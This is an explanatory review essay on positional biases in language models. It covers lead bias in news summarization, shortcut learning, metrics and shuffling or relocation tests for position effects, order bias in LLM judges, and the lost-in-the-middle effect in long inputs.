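# Positional Regularities in Training Text and Whether Preference Tuning Amplifies or Corrects Them

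## What is a positional regularity, and when does relying on it become a shortcut?

A positional regularity is a statistical link between where something appears in a text and how important, relevant or predictable it is. News reports have a strong one, because journalists put the main point in the opening sentences and the details further down. In ordinary prose, the last few words usually predict the next word better than words from a page earlier. Language models trained on such text can come to rely on where information appears when they should rely on its content. Developers then adjust most models using judgments, from people or other models, about which of two answers is better. Those judgments might correct a reliance on position, or they might reinforce it, especially if the raters favor the same positions as the text.

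Researchers use a rule called lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences, as a baseline for summarizing news. It works very well for a cricket report in the CNN/Daily Mail collection, a standard set of articles with human-written summaries. The report's first three sentences give the result and the leading scorers, and the human summary has nearly the same wording. Lead-3 fails completely on another article from the collection, which *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* (Grenander, Dong and colleagues, 2019) uses as an example. The human summary of that article reports that Memories Pizza, in an Indiana town, shut down after an online threat, and that its owners had said they would not cater a same-sex wedding. Those facts appear further down the article, and the first three sentences consist of the phrase "Standing up for what you believe" and two questions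 about what that costs and what it brings.

On average the rule does well, because stories like the cricket report are common. Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018), in *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*, picked out the article sentences that best match each human summary. Only 28.3% of those sentences in CNN/Daily Mail, and 11.4% in a collection from the New York Times, came from the second half of the article.

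### When a rule becomes a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that works on the data a model learned from and fails when the regularity behind it is absent. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), whose simplest example is about position. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures that broke it, because it had learned the locations and ignored the shapes. Both rules fit the training pictures equally well, so the network had no basis there for preferring shape. Geirhos and colleagues add that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the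 beholder".

Lead-3 fits this definition. Grenander and colleagues scored it with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the human summary on a scale from 0 to 100. On the hundred test articles whose best summary sentences appear earliest, lead-3 scored 46.2, and the best possible choice of sentences scored 50.5. On the hundred articles whose best sentences appear latest, lead-3 scored only 20.2, while the best possible choice scored 42.2.

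### How language models learn, in stages

In pretraining, a model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers to give a higher probability to whatever word comes next. The text has no labels showing which sentences matter. The resulting base model may have learned any positional regularity that helped it predict the next word. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on requests paired with good answers, such as articles paired with human-written summaries. If those summaries draw mostly on the articles' openings, these examples also contain a positional regularity.

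Preference tuning works from comparisons. A rater looks at two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

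P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point advantage gives it a 73% chance. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty with strength β (beta) keeps the model close to the version that began this stage, called the reference policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices, again with a reference policy and a β. In either method, developers can replace the human rater with a language model, called an LLM judge.

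### Two meanings of "position bias"

Researchers use "position bias" for two different faults. Source-position bias is using more material from some part of the input than the task calls for. The best-known case is lead bias, the overuse of a document's opening sentences. Presentation-order bias is a rater's tendency to favor a candidate answer because it comes first or last. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, study similar faults under one name: models that prefer a particular slot among multiple-choice options, and models that miss a relevant document because of its place in a long input.

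Both faults can occur in a single judgment. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, gave LLM judges a news article and two summaries of it, then repeated the test with the summaries swapped. Swapping does not change which summary is better, so a judge that chooses the summary shown first both times must be wrong at least once. Researchers can detect this error without knowing which summary is better.

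Swapping the order of the summaries exposes only presentation-order bias. Developers can also keep that bias from systematically favoring either summary by showing each pair in both orders or in random order. Neither measure helps when a rater prefers summaries built from the article's opening. That rater picks the same summary in both orders and so passes the swap test, and the model learns the preference in training.

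### Bias compared with what?

Using position is not in itself an error. In a news story the opening is where the main point usually is, and a summarizer that ignored this would throw away good evidence. Something similar holds for web pages in general. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, who work for a company that runs a highlighting service, studied 120 web documents with highlights from at least twelve readers each. The highlights cluster toward the start. A rule that kept only the opening fifth of each document scored 0.097 for retaining highlighted sentences, where a random selection scored about zero. The two then compared each highlighted sentence only with unhighlighted ones of similar length at about the same depth. The opening-fifth rule dropped to 0.003, as it had to, since it consists of position and nothing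 else. A ranking by the language model GPT-5.4 still scored 0.196. Position was one clue to what these readers kept, and content was another. (The authors are careful to add that highlights record what readers chose to keep, which may differ from what is objectively important.)

A model is biased only relative to what the task requires. Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024), in *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, define bias relative to human summaries. If the human summaries of a collection draw mostly on the opening and the model's summaries do too, the model is behaving as desired. In their invented example of bias, a man loses his phone on a kayaking trip and finds it at the end. The human summary includes the recovery, but the model's summary stops at the loss. The same habit can count as bias in one collection and not in another. *ARC*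 (2025), a study of long-document summaries, reports that models draw mostly on the beginning and end of their input, which departs from the human summaries in one collection of legal cases but roughly matches the human pattern in a second dataset.

The measure that Chhabra and colleagues propose has four steps.

1. For each sentence of a model's summary, find the article sentence it most resembles.
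2. Divide every article into the same number of nearly equal segments (they use ten), so that long and short articles become comparable, and note which segment the matching sentence falls in.
3. Do the same for the human summaries.
4. Compute the Wasserstein distance between the two resulting distributions.

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the share moved times the distance it moves. For ordered categories it reduces to a short sum, which *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) applies to survey answers on a ten-point scale. One adds up the shares from left to right in each distribution, takes the difference between the running totals at each step, and sums the differences without their signs:

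W = Σ |F_model(k) − F_human(k)|

Here F(k) is the share of summary sentences that come from segment k or earlier. With three segments and invented numbers:

| | Opening | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries, share | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Model summaries, share | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Human, running total | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Model, running total | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

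The distance is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 segments. Moving the shares directly gives the same answer. The model has 0.3 too much in the opening; 0.2 of it must go one segment along, to the middle, and 0.1 must go two segments along, to the end, which makes 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Had the human summaries also taken 0.8 from the opening and 0.1 from each of the other segments, the distance would be zero, however lopsided both look. (The 0.4 is not comparable with the distances that Chhabra and colleagues publish, because they do not state their unit.)

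The distance does not show the direction of the bias. A second model with shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 is also 0.4 away from the human summaries, though it uses the opening too little. In *PoSum-Bench*, Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues propose a measure for summaries of conversations that gives both the direction and the size of the bias. A more serious problem is that pooling all the articles can hide errors. Suppose the human summary of one article draws on its opening and that of another on its end, while the model does the reverse. The distance is then zero, even though the model is wrong on both articles.

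The measure also depends on matching summary sentences to the right source sentences, which is hard when a summary rewords everything. Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025), in *Not Lost After All*, checked several matching methods against the choices of professional annotators. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, matching by shared word pairs had a precision of 50%, while a neural network that processes the two sentences together reached 78%. Word-pair matching also credited too little to the beginnings of articles and too much to the ends, so it could produce a positional pattern where none exists. Chhabra and colleagues tried a second matching method and got almost the same distance for one model on Reddit posts, 0.046 against 0.044, but both of their methods count shared words and may well make the same mistakes.

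Finally, using human summaries as the standard can hide a model's bias. If the people who wrote them relied too much on the opening because they were in a hurry, a model that copies their habit scores as unbiased.

### Moving the information, shuffling the document

The distance describes how a model behaves on unaltered documents. To test whether position causes that behavior, researchers change the position while keeping the content the same.

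The relocation test changes the position of the information a task requires. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and then varied the position of that passage. The right answer stays the same, so accuracy should too. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly without any passages and 88.3% with only the right passage. A score near 56% at some position therefore means that the model gained almost nothing from being given the right passage. Li and colleagues reduce the result to one number, accuracy at the best position minus accuracy at the worst. This is convenient, but it does not show which position was worst, and because it cannot be negative, chance variation alone will produce some gap.

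Liu and colleagues found the same trends when they put the other passages in random order and told the models that the order was random. This test matters because search engines list the best results first, so a model might reasonably give more weight to the first passage. With that explanation addressed, relocation is strong evidence that position affects the outcome in a task where it shouldn't. It doesn't show where the effect comes from, since a habit learned from text and a built-in property of the network could produce the same curve.

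Relocation is harder to apply to a news story, where moving the last sentence to the top leaves "he" and "the storm" without anything to refer to. Some researchers therefore move whole articles. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that summaries of several news articles resemble the first one most. Rahimi and colleagues joined two documents in both possible orders. The order changed the number of sentences the models drew from each document by less than one on average. Within each document, the models took material from the same places in 27 of 30 comparisons. The researchers interpret this as a consistent judgment of what is important. That may be right, but models that always drew from the opening of each document would be just as consistent, so swapping whole documents cannot rule out lead bias within them.

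In the shuffling test, Kedzie and colleagues trained one model on documents with their sentences in random order and an otherwise identical model on normal documents, then tested both on normal documents. If the model trained on shuffled documents did worse, the other had learned to use sentence position. Shuffled training lowered the score from 35.7 to 25.6 on the New York Times collection. On personal stories from Reddit, it lowered the score only from 13.6 to 13.5, though with just 48 test stories, the test could have missed a small effect.

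Shuffling an article's sentences removes its coherence as well as its positional clues, as Grenander and colleagues point out, so they separated the two effects by reversing the sentences instead. A reversed article reads almost as badly as a shuffled one, but position remains a reliable clue because the main point now comes last. Their summarizer scored 33.9 when trained and tested on normal articles, 33.6 on reversed articles, and 29.7 on shuffled ones. Losing the positional clues evidently lowered the score more than losing coherence, which had little effect.

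That conclusion does not hold for every task. Some researchers shuffle the text only at test time, which shows what a trained model depends on. In *Conditional Neural Generation using Sub-Aspect Functions for Extractive News Summarization* (2020), this hurt a summarizer badly when its settings favored position, and much less when they favored importance or variety. *eTracer* (2026) tests a system that finds source sentences supporting or contradicting a statement. It reports a 21.1% relative drop in the detection of contradictions after shuffling, but attributes the drop to lost coherence. The system also had an accuracy of 0.75 on natural contradictions anywhere in a document, which suggests that it was not simply relying on the training data's placement of contradictions at the end.

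Shuffling at test time can also miss a shortcut. Kedzie and colleagues suspect that news summarizers mostly learn to recognize the style of an opening sentence. Such a model would find the original opening wherever the shuffle had put it, so its score would stay about the same even though it didn't understand the article. And a drop in score after shuffling shows only that a model uses position, which a good news summarizer should do. Testing whether it uses position too much requires articles like the one about the pizzeria, where the opening is a poor guide and the facts are further down.

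## Why do news summarizers favor the opening of an article?

Reporters usually write a news story as an inverted pyramid, with the facts in roughly descending order of importance. A reader who stops after two paragraphs still learns what happened, and an editor who is short of space can cut from the bottom. Kedzie and colleagues give the example of a report on Hurricane Gilbert that begins with the storm's course and the civil defense alert, and only later describes how the storm formed. People who summarize such stories mostly pick the facts that the reporter put first, so lead-3, which uses an article's first three sentences as the summary, does very well.

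How well an article's opening works as a summary depends on the collection. *Make Lead Bias in Your Favor* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) compares lead baselines with summarization models on six news datasets, mainly by ROUGE-1, which counts the single words a summary shares with a reference summary. On CNN/Daily Mail, the first three sentences (lead-3) scored 40.3. BERTSUM, a neural network trained on that collection's human summaries, scored 43.9, and GPT-2, a language model without that training, scored 29.3. On the BBC collection XSum, the first sentence scored only 16.3, against 47.2 for a network trained on XSum's own summaries. Part of this gap arises because XSum uses the introductory sentence of each BBC page as the summary and removes it from the article, so the remaining text starts after the original lead.

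### Sentence position before and after neural networks

Programs that pick out important sentences used position long before neural networks, at first on technical papers. In *Machine-Made Index for Technical Literature* (1958), Phyllis Baxendale of IBM examined 200 paragraphs and found that the topic sentence came first in 85% of them and last in another 7%. H. P. Edmundson's *New Methods in Automatic Extracting* (1969) scored sentences by their location and their use of title words, cue words and the document's frequent words. Location was the most useful single feature. In news, an article's opening is hard to beat as a summary. Kedzie and colleagues cite 1990s work by Brandow, Mitze and Rau and a 2005 paper by Ani Nenkova on the DUC summarization contests for this point.

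Edmundson gave his program the location clue by hand. In 2018, Kedzie and colleagues tested neural extractive summarizers, which copy selected sentences from the article. Most of these networks received only the words of each sentence, in order, and had to learn from the training data whether and how to use position. The researchers trained them on three news collections, personal stories from Reddit, transcripts of office meetings, and medical journal articles, whose abstracts served as the human summaries.

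The table gives the ROUGE-2 results for one of the networks. ROUGE-2 here is the percentage of the human summary's word pairs that also occur in the extract. "Lead" means the document's opening words, up to the length allowed for a summary (100 words for news).

| Collection | Lead | Network, normal training | Network, shuffled training | Best possible sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 24.4 | 25.6 | 21.7 | 36.2 |
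| New York Times | 32.3 | 35.7 | 25.6 | 48.9 |
| DUC news | 21.5 | 22.8 | 21.2 | 31.8 |
| Reddit stories | 10.9 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| Office meetings | 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| Medical articles | 9.3 | 17.7 | 14.9 | 25.0 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, the best possible choice of sentences scores 11.8 points higher than the lead, while the trained network scores only 1.2 points higher, about a tenth of the possible gain. The network achieved about an eighth of the possible gain on the DUC articles, a fifth on the New York Times, and about half on each of the other three collections.

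Shuffling the training documents also lowered the network's score on medical articles by 2.8 points, a larger drop than on the DUC articles and proportionally about the same as on CNN/Daily Mail. Medical papers have their own fixed order, from background to conclusions, and the network may have learned where in that order the abstract's content tends to be. On all three news collections, the network trained on shuffled documents scored below the lead baseline, a simple rule that selects an article's opening sentences. On medical articles, it still scored more than five points above that baseline.

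On CNN/Daily Mail, 58% of the sentences the network selected were also in the lead summary, and training on shuffled articles cut this to 35.2%. The overlap was similar on Reddit, where shuffling made almost no difference, so the 58% is weaker evidence than it sounds. In a more informative test, Kedzie and colleagues blanked out every noun in both training and testing, and the score of a similar network on CNN/Daily Mail fell only from 25.4 to 25.3. Removing nouns lowered the score from 5.5 to 3.8 on meetings and from 17.0 to 15.7 on medical articles. A summarizer that scores almost as well without nouns cannot be relying much on who did what to whom. The networks did learn to skip quotations in the lead, which suggests that they recognized some features of form.

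### How training rewards position

These collections don't include labels showing which article sentences each human summary came from, so Kedzie and colleagues had to create them. A program picks sentences from the article one at a time, always choosing the one that most increases the word overlap with the human summary. It labels the picked sentences 1 and the rest 0. If the human summary repeats the article's opening, the opening sentences get the 1s.

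The network then gives every sentence a probability of being picked, and training adjusts the network to reduce a loss:

L = −Σ [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ]

Here y_i is the label of sentence i and p_i is the network's probability. A confident right answer adds almost nothing to the loss, and a confident wrong answer adds a lot. (Kedzie and colleagues also give extra weight to the 1s, because they are rare. This would change the figures in the next paragraph but not the argument.)

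Suppose, with invented numbers, that every article has 18 sentences. Each of the first three has a 50% chance of carrying the label 1, and each of the other fifteen has a 10% chance, so an article has three 1s on average. A network that cannot tell the sentences apart does best by giving each a probability of 1/6, and its average loss is 8.11 per article. A network that uses only position gives 0.5 to the first three sentences and 0.1 to the rest, and its average loss is 6.96, which is 14% lower.

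Position is also easy to learn because it works the same way on every article, whereas the signs of important content vary with the story, from the score in a match report to the death toll in an earthquake. The network will therefore probably learn to use position early in training, and after that it learns less about content from the labels, because each sentence changes the network in proportion to the difference between p_i and y_i. For an opening sentence labeled 1, that difference is 0.5 while the network gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.1 once the network gives it a probability of 0.9.

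Sentences that break the position rule still have a strong effect on training, and they are not rare in CNN/Daily Mail. News data therefore contain evidence against relying on position alone, unlike the pictures of stars and moons. But no simple rule covers the exceptions, and a network has to learn something about content to gain from them.

Abstractive summarizers, which write the summary in their own words, need no labels. Their training raises the probability of each next word of the human summary, given the article and the words so far. This creates much the same incentive, because if the next word usually occurs in the opening, a model lowers its loss by drawing on the opening. But the material often appears later in the article too. Zhu and colleagues measured the share of words in a CNN/Daily Mail summary, excluding very common ones, that also appear in the article. The median was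 84%, and it fell only to 78% after they removed the article's first three sentences. Matching single words is a crude measure, because a name that recurs throughout the story counts each time it appears in the summary. Still, the figures suggest that many summaries could have drawn on later parts of the article, and that the opening is useful mainly because it has the needed facts together.

### Making the opening a training signal

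Zhu and colleagues saw an opportunity in this. If reporters put a summary at the top, every news article contains a free training example. The researchers removed the first three sentences of each article and trained a model to write them from the rest. (Grenander and colleagues took the opposite course and trained their summarizer to depend less on position.)

Some openings, like the one about the pizzeria, are poor summaries, so Zhu and colleagues filtered the articles. They took three years of news from the index of the Bing search engine and kept only articles in which at least 65% of the opening's words, again excluding the very common ones, recurred further down. This filter, together with limits on length, removed about 95% of the articles and left 21.4 million. They continued training BART and T5, two general-purpose networks for writing text, on these articles and then tested both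 without showing them any human summaries.

BART's ROUGE-1 score rose from 32.8 to 40.5 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 19.3 to 26.2 on XSum. T5 improved by a similar amount on XSum but fell from 39.7 to 38.5 on CNN/Daily Mail. BART's score on CNN/Daily Mail is almost the same as that of lead-3, a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences, so BART may have simply learned to copy the lead.

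Zhu and colleagues argue that it had not. During this training the model never sees the opening it has to write, so copying the first lines of its input rarely helps. On XSum, they found that after this training a larger share of the word sequences in BART's summaries did not occur in the article's first sentence. In their CNN/Daily Mail example, though, the retrained BART's summary follows the article's first three sentences in order, with some clauses cut. One example proves little, but a plausible explanation is that the training teaches a model to write text that resembles a lead, and a complete article already has such text at the top.

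### What the first chat models did

By 2023, people could ask a chat model for a summary without first training it on example summaries. Chhabra and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2 and Dolly-v2, and compared which parts of the source text the models and human writers drew on. They used three news datasets (CNN/Daily Mail, News Summary and XSum) and a set of Reddit posts.

The human summaries in CNN/Daily Mail and News Summary draw heavily on the opening, while those in XSum and Reddit draw about evenly on the whole text. The chat models came close to the human pattern on CNN/Daily Mail and News Summary, and all except Dolly-v2 also did so on Reddit. On XSum, the chat models favored the opening, unlike the human summaries. BART without fine-tuning was far from the human pattern on all four collections.

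A close match on CNN/Daily Mail is hard to interpret because a model would draw on the opening whether it selected the most important facts or just favored openings. XSum makes it possible to distinguish the two, and there the models relied too much on the opening. Chhabra and colleagues suspect that extreme compression is the cause. XSum articles run to as many as 286 sentences and the summaries to one or two, so a model with room for a single point may take it from near the top.

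Two features of the comparison may have exaggerated the difference. First, an XSum summary was written as the article's lead, to cover the whole story, and a model receives only the text that followed it. Second, the researchers traced summary sentences to their sources by shared words. Rahimi and colleagues found that on XSum this method can underestimate how much a summary draws on the beginning of an article. If the human summaries reword the article more than the chat models' summaries do, this error would make the human summaries look less dependent on the opening than they are.

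Choosing a summarizer for XSum by its ROUGE-2 score would have favored the more biased models. Those whose pattern was further from the human one tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. On Reddit the relationship was reversed, with a correlation of about −0.89. Both correlations are based on only five models.

All of these results are dated, since GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old and the networks that Kedzie and colleagues trained are even older.

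### Does the first of several articles count for more?

Much recent work gives a model several sources at once and varies their order. The inverted pyramid is no reason to favor the first article in a set, so any advantage that article has needs another explanation.

The clearest positive result comes from *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (December 2025), which used 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supportive, one neutral and one opposed. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each set in all six possible orders, with instructions to represent all sides fairly. The summaries were closer to whichever article came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore, which compares texts by the meaning of their words in context and normally has a maximum of 1. Similarity to the second and third articles did not differ. Two other measures, one of shared word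 sequences and one of factual support, showed no significant effect.

The study tested one model on one topic and found a modest effect. The effect may be more on framing than on facts, since the study suggests that the model adopts the first article's vocabulary and line of argument. But the statistical test treated the summaries as independent, although every article appeared in every position. A paired comparison would probably have been more sensitive, so the two null results are not strong evidence that the effect is absent in those cases.

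In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) tested whether summaries of political news are more or less fair when a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article comes first. They compared each arrangement with a random order, using 13 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and five measures of fairness, such as neutral tone and the balance between political views. None of the 195 tests found a significant difference.

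I would be wary of reading this as a contradiction.

None of the five measures records how much of a summary comes from the first article. Each overlap score is a single figure for each model and article order, and it could stay almost the same even if the model favored the first article at the expense of the others. The reported p-values are also odd, because they all lie between 0.497 and 0.695. Even with no real effect, about ten of the 195 tests should fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. Either the reported values are averages or the test was very insensitive.

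*A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested nine models, including newer ones, on video. The models received two or four clips at a time and summarized each clip. The bias score is negative when earlier clips get better coverage and positive when later ones do. On news clips, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed within one point of zero. With two short clips of household activities, GPT-5.4 scored −15.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 17.9, but with four such clips both scored between 1 and 3. Each setting had only 27 groups of clips, so some of the larger values may be noise. The news result also uses a different measure of coverage from the others, based on how much wording a summary shares with a very short reference summary. Together, these three studies do not establish a general preference for the first source.

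### Long documents and conversations

Outside news, summarizers often show a different pattern from lead bias. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) examined how well summaries of debates reflect each speaker. By default, every model tested showed a strong effect of speaking order, and all except GPT-5 favored early and late speakers over those in the middle. The legal cases in *ARC* showed a similar U-shaped pattern. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) found in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* that models of the GPT-4o generation were often less accurate about the middle documents of a long input, which is a separate problem from covering them too briefly.

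*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' summaries of 150 novels with the human-written plot summaries on Wikipedia. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and another language model matched each summary sentence to the chapters it describes. The models' summaries emphasized the ends of the novels more than the human summaries did, which a habit of favoring openings carried over from news cannot explain.

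Summaries of shorter conversations and reviews lean slightly toward the beginning, at least in older models. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) split news interviews and product reviews into thirds and measured how similar each third was to the summary. For Llama 3 8B on interviews, average similarity was 0.847 for the first third, 0.834 for the middle and 0.828 for the last. Across four models, 4.0% to 7.6% of summaries were closer to the first third than to the middle by more than 0.05, which the researchers count as primacy bias. They do not report how many summaries leaned as far toward the middle, and they did not compare the summaries with human ones. An interview usually opens by introducing the guest and the subject, so a good summary might lean the same way.

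There is little recent evidence on ordinary news articles. *Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (2025) reports that language models often emphasize different events from those in human summaries. Lead bias could cause this, but so could many other things. Li and colleagues find that larger and newer models are less sensitive to position, but they tested multiple-choice and multi-document tasks, not summarization.

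There seems to be no published measurement yet of which parts of a text GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 draw on when they summarize it. The newest models in the text studies above are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their results are for novels. The XSum result, from the GPT-3.5 generation, is still the clearest evidence that a chat model favors the opening of a news article when people do not.

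## How much do language models still neglect the middle of a long input?

Summaries of debates and legal cases tend to favor the beginning and end of the source. Researchers get cleaner evidence of this tendency by moving the passage that answers a question to different positions in the input. In 2023, moving that passage to the middle of a few pages of text lowered a leading model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. On a similar but easier test in 2026, large models lost two or three points in English. Researchers have published few results by position for inputs of hundreds of thousands of words, so much less is known about inputs that long.

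### The 2023 experiment

Liu and colleagues used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an answer in a Wikipedia paragraph. They surrounded that paragraph with the most relevant passages that lacked the answer, as ranked by a search program, so the distractors were often close to the topic. For a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics, one distractor was about Maria Goeppert Mayer, a later laureate. With 20 passages, the input was about 2,950 tokens (words and word fragments) long.

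The table shows the percentage of questions that four of the models answered correctly, by the position of the right passage.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 16.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 4.5 |
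| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 4.2 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's results form a U-shaped curve. The model did better when the relevant passage was at the start of the input (a primacy effect) or, to a lesser extent, at the end (a recency effect) than when it was in the middle. Researchers call this dip the lost-in-the-middle effect. When the relevant passage was tenth, the model scored below the 56.1% it achieved without any passages. GPT-4, which Liu and colleagues tested on 500 questions, scored higher but had a similar dip.

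The effect varied widely between models even then. LongChat did no better with the right passage at the end than in the middle, and the gaps for MPT and Claude-1.3 were under five points. A model with a small gap could still use the passages poorly. Claude-1.3 scored 76.1% when given only the right passage, but at most 60.1% when the input included 19 others.

A second task involved almost no language. The model received a list of paired random identifiers and had to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect with up to 300 pairs, or about 15,000 tokens. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that accepted longer inputs fell to 45.6% in its worst case, but its score rose to 100% when Liu and colleagues put the requested identifier before the list as well as after it. Repeating the question in the same way made little difference in the Wikipedia test, so placing the question after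 the passages did not fully explain the difficulty there.

### A similar test on newer models

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published results from a similar test with 20 documents per question. They put the document with the answer first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last, and used 500 questions in each of four languages. The table shows the gap between the best and worst positions, in percentage points. The models answered without a long reasoning stage.

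| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The numbers in the Qwen names give the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The smallest model has much larger gaps than the rest, but above that size, larger models have only a weak advantage. Averaged over the four languages, the gap is 4.1 points for both Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4, although DeepSeek-V4 is 200 times larger.

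A two-point gap may be due to chance alone. Suppose moving the document changed a model's result on 8% of the questions, as often for the better as for the worse. With 500 questions, the best and worst of five positions would then differ by about two points on average. But most of the models did somewhat worse in the middle, and chance is less likely to produce the same pattern in so many of them.

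The two tables come from tests with different distractors, so they do not show that the gap fell from 22 points to 2. Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random from the same collection, so most were probably unrelated to the question. In the 2023 study, random distractors raised every model's accuracy, although the models still had trouble with the middle. Claude-1.3 already had a gap of only 4.2 points in that study, with the harder distractors.

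### Multiple choice and reasoning before answering

Li and colleagues tested models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, putting the right answer at A every time, then at B, C and D. Qwen3-1.7B's scores had a gap of 15.3 points between answer positions when it answered directly. When the prompt also contained five solved examples, its score dropped by 56.9 points as the right answer moved from A to B. The same examples raised DeepSeek-V3.2's gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points, so the prompt can introduce a bias.

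Adding the instruction "Let's think step by step" cut the gap to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points with or without the instruction, and 8.1 with five worked examples of reasoning. Even with the instruction, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had one of 29.5 in Arabic. Each language had 1,425 questions, so these gaps are far too large to be chance. The questions had only four short options, so these results are more relevant to models choosing between candidate answers than to models reading long inputs.

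Li and colleagues repeated the document test with DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 writing out a long chain of reasoning before they answered, and both curves became flatter. They describe models that reason this way as nearly immune to position bias, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two models by one company.

They also examined 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly more often with reasoning, counting all five positions together. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 cases and had not cited the most relevant document in 18. They found no explanation for the other 22. Because they chose the questions by total correct answers across positions, the breakdown explains the gain in accuracy better than it explains the flatter curve.

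### Why 20 documents say little about a million tokens

A model's context window is the longest input it can accept. Some current models have windows of a million tokens, and an input of 2,950 tokens fills only 0.3% of that. In the 20-passage test, the passage containing the answer is fewer than 3,000 tokens from the question, and the input contains 19 other passages. In the middle of a full million-token window, that passage would be half a million tokens from the question, and the input would contain more than 6,000 others of the same size.

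The shape of the curve can also change with input length. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, measured length as a share of the model's context window. They tested six openly available models with windows of 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens on small true-or-false puzzles. In one puzzle, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. A retrieval question asks about a stated fact (is Julie younger than Julian?), and a reasoning question requires both (is Samantha younger than Julian?). The researchers put the facts at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text that filled 6% to 100% of the window.

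When inputs filled up to about half of the context window, accuracy followed the familiar U-shaped pattern, higher for facts at the start or end than for facts in the middle. In longer inputs, the advantage of the start faded, but the advantage of the end remained. When the window was full, Llama 3 70B did best on reasoning questions with facts at the end, less well with facts in the middle, and worst with facts at the start.

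Veseli and colleagues say that the lost-in-the-middle effect disappears in long inputs, but this follows partly from how they measure it:

effect = (start − middle) + (end − middle), if the start and end both beat the middle; otherwise 0

Suppose accuracy is 90% at the start, 70% in the middle and 90% at the end. The effect is 20 + 20 = 40 points. If accuracy at the start then falls to 65%, the effect is zero, even though accuracy in the middle is still 70%.

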